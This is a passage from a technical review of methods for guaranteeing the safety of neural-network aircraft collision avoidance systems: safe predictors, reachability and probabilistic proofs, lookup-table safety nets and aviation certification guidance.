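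The safe predictor satisfies the strict requirement because its formula contains the regions. It ranks the climb last just above the meeting point and the descent last just below it, however badly its networks are trained. This is an advance on the 2019 result, but its practical value at such a point is small, because an error of a few feet in the measured altitude would still make the predictor place the aircraft on the wrong side of the boundary.

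### The safe predictor on two of the nine networks

Mell and colleagues built safe predictors for two previous advisories, "clear of conflict" and "climb 1500". They computed the unsafeable regions with the public code from the 2019 work and required that, inside each region, the corresponding advisory not have the highest score. This constraint doesn't give a convex set, so they used a stricter one that requires the forbidden advisory to have the lowest score.

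The proximity functions depend on a distance from each state to each region. Mell and colleagues replaced the true distance with a function that is zero inside the region and positive everywhere else, which is all the theorem requires. In their plot for "climb 1500", the trained proximity function rises quickly to 1 outside the region, so the constraint affects few states beyond it.

Nine constraints allow up to 2⁹ = 512 overlap patterns, but 30 predictors were enough. They share four hidden layers of 45 units, and each adds two hidden layers of its own:

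- ordinary network: 6 × 45 = 270 hidden units
- safe predictor: 4 × 45 + 30 × 2 × 45 = 180 + 2,700 = 2,880 hidden units

With four inputs and nine outputs, the ordinary network has about 11,000 weights and the safe predictor has about 143,000. Both are small compared with the table. In the version of VerticalCAS that Christensen and colleagues used, the grid for one previous advisory has 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 states, each with nine scores, for a total of about 36 million numbers.

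Mell and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 80 percent of the states and tested them on the rest. Accuracy is the percentage of states in which the network's advisory matches the table's. A violation is a state in which the network's advisory is unsafeable.

| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Ordinary | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69% | 0.00% |
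| Climb 1500 | Ordinary | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb 1500 | Safe predictor | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the theorem, so counting violations on the test states only checks that the program implements the formula correctly. The accuracy figures are measurements, and no theorem guarantees how closely a safe predictor will match this table after 500 passes through the data. Accuracy could have been much lower with other regions or another table.

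### How much the accuracy figures show

Mell and colleagues take the figures to indicate that enforcing safety did not reduce accuracy in this example. That is a fair description of the networks they trained, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints, because the safe predictor also has more than ten times as many hidden units. The constraints could have lowered the accuracy while the extra units raised it.

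For "climb 1500", the safe predictor was 0.89 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network. Correcting all of the ordinary network's violations would have gained only 0.20 points, so the remaining 0.69 points must come from the additional weights, the different structure or chance.

Christensen and colleagues trained many network designs on the VerticalCAS tables, five times each. Beyond 50 to 100 units per layer, wider layers hardly improved the typical result, but the differences between training runs grew considerably. This finding may not apply to the safe predictor, which gets its extra units from parallel branches rather than wider layers. A better control would be a network with the same 30 branches and blending weights but without the step that overwrites the forbidden scores, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the constraints.

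Mell and colleagues also report only one split of the data, with a fixed random seed, and no repeated training runs. If their tables had about four million states, the test set had about 800,000, and random sampling would shift the accuracy by only a few hundredths of a point. The differences of 0.18 and 0.89 points would then be real for these particular networks, but we don't know how much they would change with new starting weights. The test is also easy because the states lie on a grid and the split is random, so nearly every test state has close neighbours in the training data.

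Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of accuracy in the states that matter most, those near the constraint regions, where the blending and the lowest-score rule change the outputs most. Mell and colleagues don't report accuracy for these states or simulate flights with the new scores.

The table may break the rule, as the real ACAS X table does in some states. An ordinary network that copies such an entry is scored as accurate even though it violates the constraint, while a safe predictor that avoids the violation is scored as inaccurate. Some of the 0.22 percent could therefore be violations that the network copied from the table. Checking the table against the same constraints would show whether this happened, but the published results don't include such a check.

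### What the regions leave out

The theorem guarantees that the network satisfies the constraints it is given. Whether these constraints cover every unsafeable advisory depends on how Mell and colleagues calculated the regions, which their description doesn't fully specify. They measure the distance to a region using the altitude difference h, the time τ and the difference between the two vertical rates, but these three quantities don't always determine whether an advisory is safeable.

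Relative altitude, relative vertical rate and τ don't determine whether "climb 1500" is safeable. Suppose the intruder is 30 feet below, τ is five seconds and both aircraft have the same vertical rate. If both are flying level, the advisory is safeable because the own aircraft will be about 120 feet above the intruder in time. If both are already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, it is not safeable, because the own aircraft already complies and the intruder stays 30 feet below. "Strengthen climb 1500" requires the same rate, so it doesn't help, and a reversal would take the own aircraft down towards the intruder.

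A region that assumes the worst intruder rate for each combination would still be safe, but it would forbid more than necessary. A region that assumes a level intruder would miss cases like the second one, so a network with no violations could still issue unsafeable advisories. Mell and colleagues don't explain which assumption applies.

If the test had counted states with no safeable advisory, even the safe predictor would have had violations, because every possible output there is unsafeable. The reported zero therefore suggests that the count leaves these states out, or that hardly any were in the test set. Julian and colleagues explicitly excluded them from their search, which makes sense for evaluating a network because no network could avoid a violation there.

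### Later work on VerticalCAS

No one appears to have published a repetition of the aircraft experiment or extended it to the other seven networks. Researchers have continued to use VerticalCAS, but with ordinary networks. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports nine networks that match the table's advisory 94.9 percent of the time, which is close to the accuracy of Mell and colleagues' ordinary networks. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also builds on the public VerticalCAS networks, but aims for probabilistic guarantees.

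The most thorough later check is in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024). It covered eight of the nine networks for intruders in level flight and handled the curved edges of the regions exactly. Only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. For each of the other six, the tool listed between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of unsafe states, taking 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one unsafe case, the network advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute and then reverses to a descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

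These results aren't directly comparable with the 3,957 counterexamples, because Teuber and colleagues required each advisory to be safe on its own, which is stricter than safeable, but ignored "clear of conflict", the advisory behind most of the earlier failures. For the "do not climb" network, straight-line approximations alone produced false counterexamples, and only the exact check could prove the network safe. In a non-exhaustive search of encounters with climbing or descending intruders, they found unsafe advisories even in the two networks that had passed.

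## From safe advisories to avoided collisions

A safe predictor can rule out unsafeable advisories, but the purpose of a collision avoidance system is to keep aircraft apart. Connecting the two takes an argument about the closed loop, meaning the system and the aircraft considered together over time, with each advisory changing the next input. The argument is an induction:

1. When the encounter begins, at least one available advisory is safeable.
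2. Whenever at least one available advisory is safeable, the system issues a safeable one.
3. If the system issues a safeable advisory and both aircraft move as modelled for the next second, at least one available advisory is safeable after that second.

Steps 2 and 3 then repeat until the encounter ends. No near mid-air collision can happen before then, because no advisory is safeable once the intruder is within the collision distance. Step 3 follows from the definition of safeable, which requires a later advisory that still avoids the intruder. The safe predictor's theorem proves only step 2, and only if the designer calculated the regions correctly and rounding errors don't change the result.

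### Late starts and slow pilots

An encounter can begin too late for any advisory to help. Katz and colleagues note that gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, the device that replies to other aircraft's signals, so the system needs radar or cameras to detect them. Even a well-tracked intruder can approach from far above or below when the horizontal distance is already small.

The pilot can also respond too late. TCAS advisories allow five seconds for the pilot to respond, whereas the earlier examples assumed an immediate response. In the example with ten seconds left, a five-second delay cuts the altitude gained under "climb 1500" from 211 feet to 86. The advisory is then safe only if the intruder is more than 14 feet below the own aircraft.

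A designer can recalculate the regions to account for a delay, but not for a pilot who doesn't follow the advisory. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed air traffic control instructions that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

### Intruders that manoeuvre

Jeannin and colleagues assume in their regions that the intruder keeps a constant vertical rate. Suppose it is level with the own aircraft, ten seconds away, and starts to accelerate upwards at g/8, within the range the VerticalCAS score table allows for. In ten seconds it rises 201 feet. An own aircraft that follows "climb 1500" rises 211 feet, so the two pass 10 feet apart instead of 211.

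Cleaveland and colleagues model such encounters as a game. In each round, the system issues an advisory, the pilot of the own aircraft chooses an acceleration, and then the intruder's pilot chooses one. The intruder's pilot may cause danger unintentionally, through confusion or by trying to avoid the other aircraft in a way that makes matters worse. Cleaveland and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that, under stated conditions, the own aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

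One of these conditions limits the intruder's acceleration to a level that the own aircraft can overcome. Some such limit is necessary because no strategy guarantees escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. The theorems also don't cover which advisory a particular network issues, so a designer would still have to enforce the new regions, for example with a safe predictor.

### Changes before and after the network

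The safe predictor's theorem covers the network's output scores, but step 2 is about the advisory that reaches the pilot. VerticalCAS, for instance, uses the advisory for τ = 6 seconds whenever τ is below 6. Suppose both aircraft are level, the intruder is 70 feet above, and five seconds are left. "Climb 1500" is then unsafeable, and "descend 1500" is safeable. But the predictor receives τ = 6, for which both are safeable, so it may output the climb without breaking any of its rules.

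ACAS X also processes the scores after looking them up. According to Katz and colleagues, it adds penalties that suppress descents at low altitude or advisories that conflict with the other aircraft's manoeuvre. With several intruders, it takes each advisory's lowest score over all of them and issues the advisory for which this number is highest. That can undo the guarantee, as in this invented example with three advisories:

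| | Climb | Descend | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for intruder 1, climb forbidden | −0.0001 | 2 | 0 |
| Scores for intruder 2, nothing forbidden | 5 | −3 | −4 |
| Lower of the two | −0.0001 | −3 | −4 |

The system would order a climb, although the rule for the first intruder forbids it and no rule forbids descending. The designer could prevent this by applying the prohibitions again after combining the scores. This works as long as the rules for all intruders together allow at least one advisory.

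### Tracing encounters forward

Instead of relying on the induction, one can calculate every state that an encounter could reach. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer divide the input space into small boxes, called cells, and proceed as follows:

1. A verification tool finds every advisory that the network could issue somewhere in each cell.
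2. Starting from the cells where an encounter can begin, the program calculates where the aircraft could be one second later under each of these advisories.
3. It marks every cell that overlaps with the result as reachable and continues from those cells.
4. It stops without a proof if a near mid-air collision becomes reachable. If the set of reachable cells stops changing, the system is safe for all future time.

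Suppose a cell covers intruders 200 to 210 feet above an aircraft that is climbing at 10 to 12 feet per second, and the advisory makes the aircraft accelerate upwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. After one second the aircraft has risen 16.1 to 18.1 feet, so the intruder is between 181.9 and 193.9 feet above it. The program marks every cell that touches this range, including parts of those cells that no real flight would reach. A proof therefore covers the real system, but a failure may be a false alarm.

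For VerticalCAS, the analysis used networks trained for intruders in level flight and 653,600 cells. Julian and Kochenderfer first gave each climb or descent advisory a single acceleration, 12.2 feet per second squared for ordinary advisories and 13.4 for strengthened ones. Under "clear of conflict", the aircraft could accelerate at up to 3 feet per second squared in either direction. They then widened the single values and the range by δ on each side until the proof failed.

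| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest separation at τ = 0 | Smallest separation in the final set | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | none | no |

At δ = 5, the smallest separation is 101 feet, one more than required. The range for an ordinary climb is then 7.2 to 17.2, which covers the 8.33 to 16.2 that the score table was designed for. But the proof doesn't cover every movement the designers considered possible, because "clear of conflict" covers accelerations only up to 8 in either direction, and the table allows up to 10.7.

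A pilot delay of up to three seconds made near mid-air collisions reachable even at δ = 0. If the intruder is just above, the network issues a descent advisory. A pilot still following an older advisory may instead climb past the intruder, which causes the network to reverse the advisory. This can happen repeatedly. Blocking the second reversal restored the safety proof.

Turning advisories left much less room for error. Julian and Kochenderfer analysed HorizontalCAS, a similar research system that orders turns, with fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Assuming exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, they proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but a slight relaxation of the turn rates made a near mid-air collision reachable. With new networks that alert more often, the proof still held when the turn rates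 were relaxed by 0.2 degrees per second. The score table lets a weak turn vary by 0.5 degrees per second in either direction and the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the proof failed because the calculation allowed the intruder to move closer than it really could.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the 45 networks for which the ten standard rules were written. They started from every possible near mid-air collision and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They rounded each earlier state to a grid and ran the networks on the rounded states. If a network issued the advisory that leads to the near collision, the search continued backward from there. Once the search reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet,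 where the system isn't yet active, it had found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision.

Bak and Tran's assumptions favoured the networks, with perfect sensors, an own aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, after making the grid finer, they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, failed to prevent a collision. These networks pass most of the 186 standard checks, so passing such checks establishes little about the safety of whole encounters.

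Bak and Tran could prove safety for a narrower range of speeds for the own aircraft, but only for a system that rounds its inputs, so the proof applies to an aircraft only if it flies with the rounding in place. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each are within 500 feet of each other for at most 0.42 seconds, so they could come that close and separate again between two checks. Bak and Tran note that larger sets of states could extend the method to continuous time.

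### Checking a network against a proven model

Teuber and colleagues split the problem into a proof about motion and a check of the network. One of their examples is a car that follows another. Suppose it is closing in at 10 metres per second, can reduce that speed by 5 metres per second every second, and makes one decision per second. It needs 10 metres to stop closing in, and waiting one more second before braking uses another 10. The controller may therefore wait only if the gap is more than 20 metres. If such a rule is stated for all speeds and gaps, a theorem prover can show that any controller that obeys it avoids a crash on a trip of any length. A verification tool can then check whether a given network's inputs and outputs obey the rule.

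Teuber and colleagues prove that this combination is valid. The rule has to hold only in the states that the motion proof covers, and that proof shows that a controller obeying the rule never leaves them. This generalizes the induction from the start of the section. A model that obeys the rule by construction, such as the safe predictor, would have the same guarantee without a search.

For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues reused Jeannin and colleagues' motion proof. As described earlier, only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed for level intruders. This isn't enough for a safe system, because VerticalCAS switches networks whenever the advisory changes. If the "do not climb" network issues an advisory to descend, the next decision comes from one of the networks that failed.

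### Probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case analysis shows whether a collision is possible, but not how likely it is. Teuber and colleagues also tested a controller for a simulated airship. The controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the input space because of unlikely gusts of wind. If the worst case can't be ruled out, an alternative is to prove that it is improbable.

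*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* does this for VerticalCAS. It also divides the inputs into cells, but calculates an upper limit P(c) on the probability that an encounter in cell c ends in a near mid-air collision:

P(c) = max over advisories a of Σ p_i · (largest P(c′) among the cells that outcome i can reach)

Here, a is any advisory the network could issue in the cell, and p_i is the probability of the aircraft's i-th possible movement under advisory a. Suppose three movements have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they can reach have limits of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. The sum is 0.005 + 0.006 + 0.020 = 0.031. If the network might also issue a second advisory with a sum of 0.012, the cell's limit is still 0.031, the larger of the two sums.

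In the model, the intruder accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or keeps its vertical rate, each with a probability of one third. The own aircraft responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, to represent a short delay. It accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. Forty seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 for every starting state, and below 0.0473 if both aircraft are level. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

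The limit of 6 percent is high partly because it applies to the worst starting state and includes the error from using cells. In a simpler version with a fixed intruder rate, coarse cells gave a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing. Smaller cells in the critical places lowered the limit for the same network to 0.372 and eventually to 0.0268. Katz and colleagues also estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision.

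The guarantee depends on the assumed probabilities, just as the worst-case proofs depend on the assumed limits. The model draws a new acceleration every second, with a 0.2 chance that it is in the wrong direction, so the chance that a pilot accelerates the wrong way for five seconds in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A crew that has misunderstood an advisory could easily accelerate the wrong way for that long.

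Probabilities can also be combined with a hard guarantee. If a proof excludes near mid-air collisions as long as its premises hold, then

P(near mid-air collision) ≤ P(late start) + P(slow or wrong response) + P(unexpected intruder) + P(wrong input) + P(computing error)

The probability that at least one failure occurs is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the failures are related. If the pilot responds slowly or wrongly with probability 0.001 and the other four failures have probability 0.0001 each, the total is at most 0.0014. A better network can't reduce this risk, most of which comes from the pilot.

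### Measurement errors near the edge of a region

A safe predictor applies its rules to the reported state, which may differ from the true one. With six seconds left and both aircraft level, "climb 1500" is unsafeable if the intruder is 16 to 62 feet above. If the intruder is 60 feet above but the instruments report 70, the rule doesn't apply, so the predictor may output this unsafeable advisory and still satisfy its specification.

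If the error never exceeds a known bound e, the designer can restore the guarantee by extending each region by e on every side. Any true state inside the original region then produces a report inside the extended one. In the safe predictor, this takes a small change to the proximity function:

ς_i(x) = 1 − exp[−(max(d(x, A_i) − e, 0)/σ₁)^σ₂]

The function is now zero up to a distance e from the region, if e and d use the same scale. The original fade around the region doesn't provide this margin, because the unconstrained predictor still has some weight there. The extended regions can also overlap in new ways, so the designer has to repeat the compatibility check and may need more predictors.

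To allow for an altitude error of up to 10 feet, the rule forbids "climb 1500" when the intruder is reported 6 to 72 feet above, instead of 16 to 62. This also excludes some climbs that would have been safeable. The problem gets much worse when the allowed error exceeds 16 feet, because the forbidden ranges for climbing and descending then overlap. With an error of up to 20 feet, the rules forbid "climb 1500" from 4 feet below to 82 feet above, and "descend 1500" from 82 feet below to 4 feet above. If the intruder is reported at the same altitude, both are forbidden, although both would be safeable if the report were exact.

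The contradiction comes from uncertainty about the intruder's altitude, not from a defect in the method. The intruder could be 18 feet above, where the climb is unsafeable, or 18 feet below, where the descent is. Better measurements or an earlier alert would help. With ten seconds left, no altitude makes "climb 1500" unsafeable in this example, so altitude errors don't affect that rule. But the time can also be wrong. If an intruder 2,500 feet away is closing at 250 feet per second instead of the reported 200, τ is 8 seconds, not 10. The regions therefore have to grow in every uncertain input.

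In their analysis of HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed position errors of up to 5 percent of the distance. The verification tool then took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells, the network could now issue either a strong left or a strong right turn advisory, and in the worst case it kept alternating between them until the aircraft met. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones.

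Many sensor errors have no strict upper limit. If the altitude error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 feet, about one reading in 370 is off by more than 15 feet. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely a network is to satisfy a rule under such noise. They divide the inputs into boxes and use a verification tool to sort the boxes into those where the rule always holds, those where it never holds, and undecided ones. If the first group has a total probability of 0.97 and the second 0.01, the probability that the network satisfies the rule lies between 0.97 and 0.99. The method splits undecided boxes until this range is narrow enough.

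Li and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu networks, among others. The method covers one output at one moment, so it doesn't give the risk over a whole encounter. Multiplying the results for successive seconds would be wrong if the errors are related, and Katz and colleagues report that errors in the measured direction of an intruder persist over time.

### Falsified reports

No error bound covers a falsified report. To allow for any possible report, the designer would have to extend every region to the whole input space, where the rules would then forbid every advisory.

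In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) described two weaknesses in TCAS II in a security advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. The first is that false position data can make non-existent aircraft appear on cockpit displays and may trigger unwanted advisories. CISA knew of no mitigation for this. The second can disable the system's advisories on aircraft with older transponders, but upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder removes it. Both weaknesses can be exploited in a laboratory, but CISA considers this unlikely elsewhere because it requires very specific conditions. It had received no reports of real attacks.

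A safe predictor would obey all its rules even if the aircraft it was responding to did not exist. A false intruder above could rule out a climb needed to avoid a real intruder below. Protection against false intruders has to come from the surveillance system, which can compare independent sources before it passes data on. Katz and colleagues describe one such check, in which the system has to interrogate an aircraft's transponder to confirm its broadcast position before using that position for collision avoidance.

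## Lookup-table safety nets and certification in aviation

The safe predictor enforces a partial rule, which excludes unsafeable advisories and leaves the choice among the others to training. A safety net enforces a complete specification, the advisory that the score table gives in each state. A neural network answers most inputs, and a small stored table overrides it on those where advance tests found a wrong answer or a verification tool could not prove the answer correct. Even a badly trained network can be used this way, because more errors only make the stored table larger.

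### One input through the check

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for VerticalCAS and for HorizontalCAS, its counterpart for turns. After training, a program runs each network at every grid point of the score table and stores the table's advisory as an exception wherever the network's advisory differs.

Suppose the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the intruder is 62 feet above and climbing at 1 foot per second, the own aircraft is climbing at 7 feet per second, and τ is 8.4 seconds. The system then takes these steps:

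1. It rounds the state to the nearest grid point, with the intruder 50 feet above and level, the own aircraft climbing at 6 feet per second, and τ at 8 seconds.
2. A check module looks for this point among the exceptions for the "clear of conflict" network.
3. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory.
4. If not, the network computes an advisory for the rounded point, and the system issues that.

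Either way, the advisory matches the table's at that grid point. This assumes that the aircraft's computer gets the same results as the computer that ran the comparison, since a tiny numerical difference could reverse a near tie. Engineers can remove this risk by repeating the comparison on the aircraft's hardware. At the speed of the researchers' workstation, checking all 36.5 million vertical grid points would take about half an hour.

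### Checking boxes of continuous inputs

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed this design for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points, rather than testing single points. For each box, a verification tool had to show that every advisory the network could issue inside it was one the table gives at one of its corners. The system stores the boxes that fail or remain undecided and uses the table's entries in them.

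Overall agreement with the table is also a poor measure of accuracy in the dangerous states. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95 percent of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a system that never gave an alert would match the table 95 percent of the time. Within 5,000 feet, only 15 percent are "clear of conflict", and most are strong turns. The two networks that Damour and colleagues selected agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of all states, but less often at short range.

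Damour and colleagues verified a reduced case, with the system's own aircraft at 438 feet per second, the intruder at 414 and no vertical separation. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast tool that computes bounds on the outputs, took about 15 minutes per network. Reluplex and a similar solver then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. Including all speeds gives 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, so the same computation would take roughly eight to ten months. They justify the fixed speeds by noting that these are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft mostly receive similar advisories, but this does not prove that the networks meet the specification at other speeds.

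Christensen and colleagues report that the stored boxes in this reduced case needed only 162 and 39 kB of memory, compared with 122 and 218 MB for the networks.

The box check covers every point between the grid points, but it doesn't require the network to match the table exactly. Suppose the only input is the distance to the intruder, and the table gives strong left at 3,000 feet and weak left at 4,000. The network passes if it gives either advisory at each distance from 3,000 to 4,000 feet, so it would pass even if it reversed the table's advisories at the two endpoints. A neighbouring box can catch this error. If the table also gives strong left at 2,000 feet, the network has to give strong left at 3,000 feet to pass the check on the box between them. But where several advisories meet, every box around a grid point may allow more than one, and the network can then disagree with the table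 at that point without failing any check.

In 87 percent of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the check establishes exact agreement. The remaining boxes lie along the boundaries between advisories.

### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues replaced the boxes with an exhaustive comparison, which needs no verification tool. HorizontalCAS has a separate network for each combination of eight values of τ and five previous advisories. For both systems, the researchers trained and tested on the same complete set of grid points. This suits the task, which is to memorise a finite table. It would be a serious mistake in most of machine learning, where a model has to handle new inputs.

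After comparing network designs, they kept the best of five training runs for each network. The final networks have 100 units per layer.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers | 3 | 5 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
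| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Average running time on a processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

ACAS X issues one advisory per second, and both systems run well within that time. However, these times are averages on a workstation. A flight computer would be slower and would need a limit on the worst-case running time.

The vertical networks have about 814,000 exceptions, and the horizontal ones about 7,500. This is surprising because, in the comparison of designs, the typical vertical network had a far smaller share of exceptions than the typical horizontal one. A few poor networks could explain the high vertical total. For example, one vertical network with exceptions at 20 percent of its points would raise the average for all nine to 2.2 percent.

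### How much memory the networks save

Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes, 4.76 MiB for the horizontal system and 222.83 MiB for the vertical one, with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need. They report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude and slightly more than one, respectively. But ACAS X is a much larger system than HorizontalCAS or VerticalCAS, which have their own, smaller tables, whose sizes follow from the number of grid points.

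The networks also store less information than those tables. Christensen and colleagues trained them to identify the best advisory and discarded the scores, which made small networks much more accurate. A fair comparison is therefore with a list of the best advisory at each grid point. One byte per point is enough for nine advisories, and the list doesn't need coordinates because an entry's position identifies its grid point.

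| Stored data | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, 4 bytes each | 41 MiB | 1,252 MiB |
| Networks and exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Best advisory only, 1 byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

By this calculation, the plain list is smaller than the safety net for both systems and needs no network. The safety net is so large because each stored exception takes 210 to 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues propose a compact format with 17 bytes per vertical exception and estimate that it would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the list in the table, but the list could shrink to 17.4 MiB if each point took half a byte.

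A 17-byte exception takes as much memory as 17 one-byte entries in a list, so the network saves memory only if it is wrong at fewer than one point in 17, or about 6 percent. The memory saved must also exceed the network's own size. This could still save memory for the full ACAS X, whose grids would have 130 million to 1.2 billion states per network at a comparable spacing. Christensen and colleagues caution that the sizes they report don't predict those of a real system.

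Discarding the scores also prevents ACAS X from averaging over several possible states or combining results for several intruders, because it can't do either with advisories alone. A replacement for the real tables would therefore have to reproduce the scores too, at least accurately enough to get every combined result right.

### Between the grid points

Christensen and colleagues describe the outputs as 100 percent correct across the "discretized" input space, meaning at the grid points. But an aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. In that case, the original tables interpolate between the scores of the surrounding grid points, whereas the safety net uses only the nearest one.

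The grid for vertical rates is coarse at high speeds, with steps of 10 feet per second. Suppose the intruder is 25 feet above and climbing at 66 feet per second, the own aircraft is climbing at 64, and τ is 10 seconds. If both keep their rates, the intruder will be 45 feet above when they meet, which is a near mid-air collision. The system rounds the rates to 70 and 60. At that grid point the gap grows by 10 feet per second, and the intruder passes 125 feet above, outside the 100-foot limit. The safety net then issues what the table prescribes for the rounded rates instead of the actual ones.

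HorizontalCAS has similar gaps. Its grid divides the direction to the intruder into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 5,000 feet away, this can shift the position sideways by about 390 feet.

A rounding error has a known limit, unlike a sensor error, so a designer can allow for it by enlarging the unsafe regions, as with bounded measurement errors. Rounding also makes the number of possible inputs finite. Bak and Tran's proof for ACAS Xu relied on such rounding, and a similar analysis might cover whole encounters with a safety net. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous inputs for future work.

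Neither version's guarantee implies the other's. The grid check proves exact agreement at isolated points, while the box check covers all the points in between but allows some leeway at the boundaries between advisories, where the choice is often most delicate.

### When the table is wrong

A safety net reproduces the table's mistakes, such as the avoidable unsafeable advisories that Jeannin and colleagues found in the real ACAS X table. If a network gave a safeable advisory in such a state, the comparison would count it as an error, and the safety net would restore the unsafeable one.

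The remedy is to correct the table before building the safety net. For a table the size of VerticalCAS's, a program could check the best advisory at each grid point against the safeability formulas and replace it if it fails. The safety net would then agree with a table that obeys the rule at every grid point, but rounding could still break the rule between grid points.

Damour and colleagues avoid the question by treating the table as the requirement. This is reasonable for certification, because the authorities have already accepted the ACAS X tables as part of a standard. The researchers still planned simulations comparing the hybrid system with the original table in operation, because they did not expect agreement with the standard to settle every doubt about a network.

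### Full agreement or a partial rule

With a safety net, training affects only the number of exceptions and therefore the memory required, whereas training a safe predictor determines which of the safeable advisories the pilot receives, including whether the pilot gets an unnecessary alert.

| | Agreement with the table | Safeable advisories only |
|---|---|---|
| Designer must provide | The best advisory at every grid point | The regions where each advisory is unsafeable |
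| Training determines | Memory needed for exceptions | Choice among safeable advisories |
| Can improve on the table | No | Yes |
| After a weight update | Needs a new comparison | Guarantee still holds |
| Between grid points | Depends on the rounding | Covered if the regions are correct |

Full agreement with the table suits a system whose table has already passed years of simulation and review, because that evidence then applies to the network too, at least at the grid points. But it also prevents the network from improving on the table at those points. At every grid point where the two differed, a safety net would have overridden even the large network that did better than its table in simulation.

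Most learned systems, such as a controller trained on flight data for a new kind of aircraft, have no complete table, so the designer can only enforce a partial rule. The designer then needs other evidence that the outputs the system produces within the rule are good ones. In the VerticalCAS experiment, the safe predictors satisfied the rule but still disagreed with the table in 3 to 5 percent of the test states.

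### What regulators ask for

Engineers normally develop aircraft software in a V-shaped process. They work down from requirements to design and code, then back up through tests at each level, and they trace each piece of code to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a set of slides from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), points out that engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements in this way.

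The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a W-shaped process, which adds steps for the learned part. Developers first define the requirements and the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system has to handle. They then select the data, train the model and verify it. Next, they convert it into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft, and verify that too. Finally, they test the whole system against its requirements.

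EASA sets out the details in a concept paper, which offers guidance ahead of binding rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Among other things, it asks developers for:

- a numerical limit on how much worse the model performs on new inputs than on its training data
- a check of the trained model, and again of the inference model, against the requirements
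- evidence that the model is stable throughout its operational design domain, including edge cases

Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets all three by construction, because no grid point is new, each one was part of the comparison, and the remaining error is zero. The argument is strong for the check against requirements if the requirement is agreement at the grid points. It is weaker for stability, because aircraft fly through a continuous domain, and a change of a fraction of a foot can move the input to another grid point. The mapping is also the researchers' own assessment, not a decision by EASA.

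A safe predictor's theorem could likewise support the check against requirements, and it applies to continuous inputs, but it covers only the rules built into the model. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, suggests that authorities also ask whether the pilot's role is realistic in abnormal situations and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment. These questions can't be answered by analyzing the network's formula.

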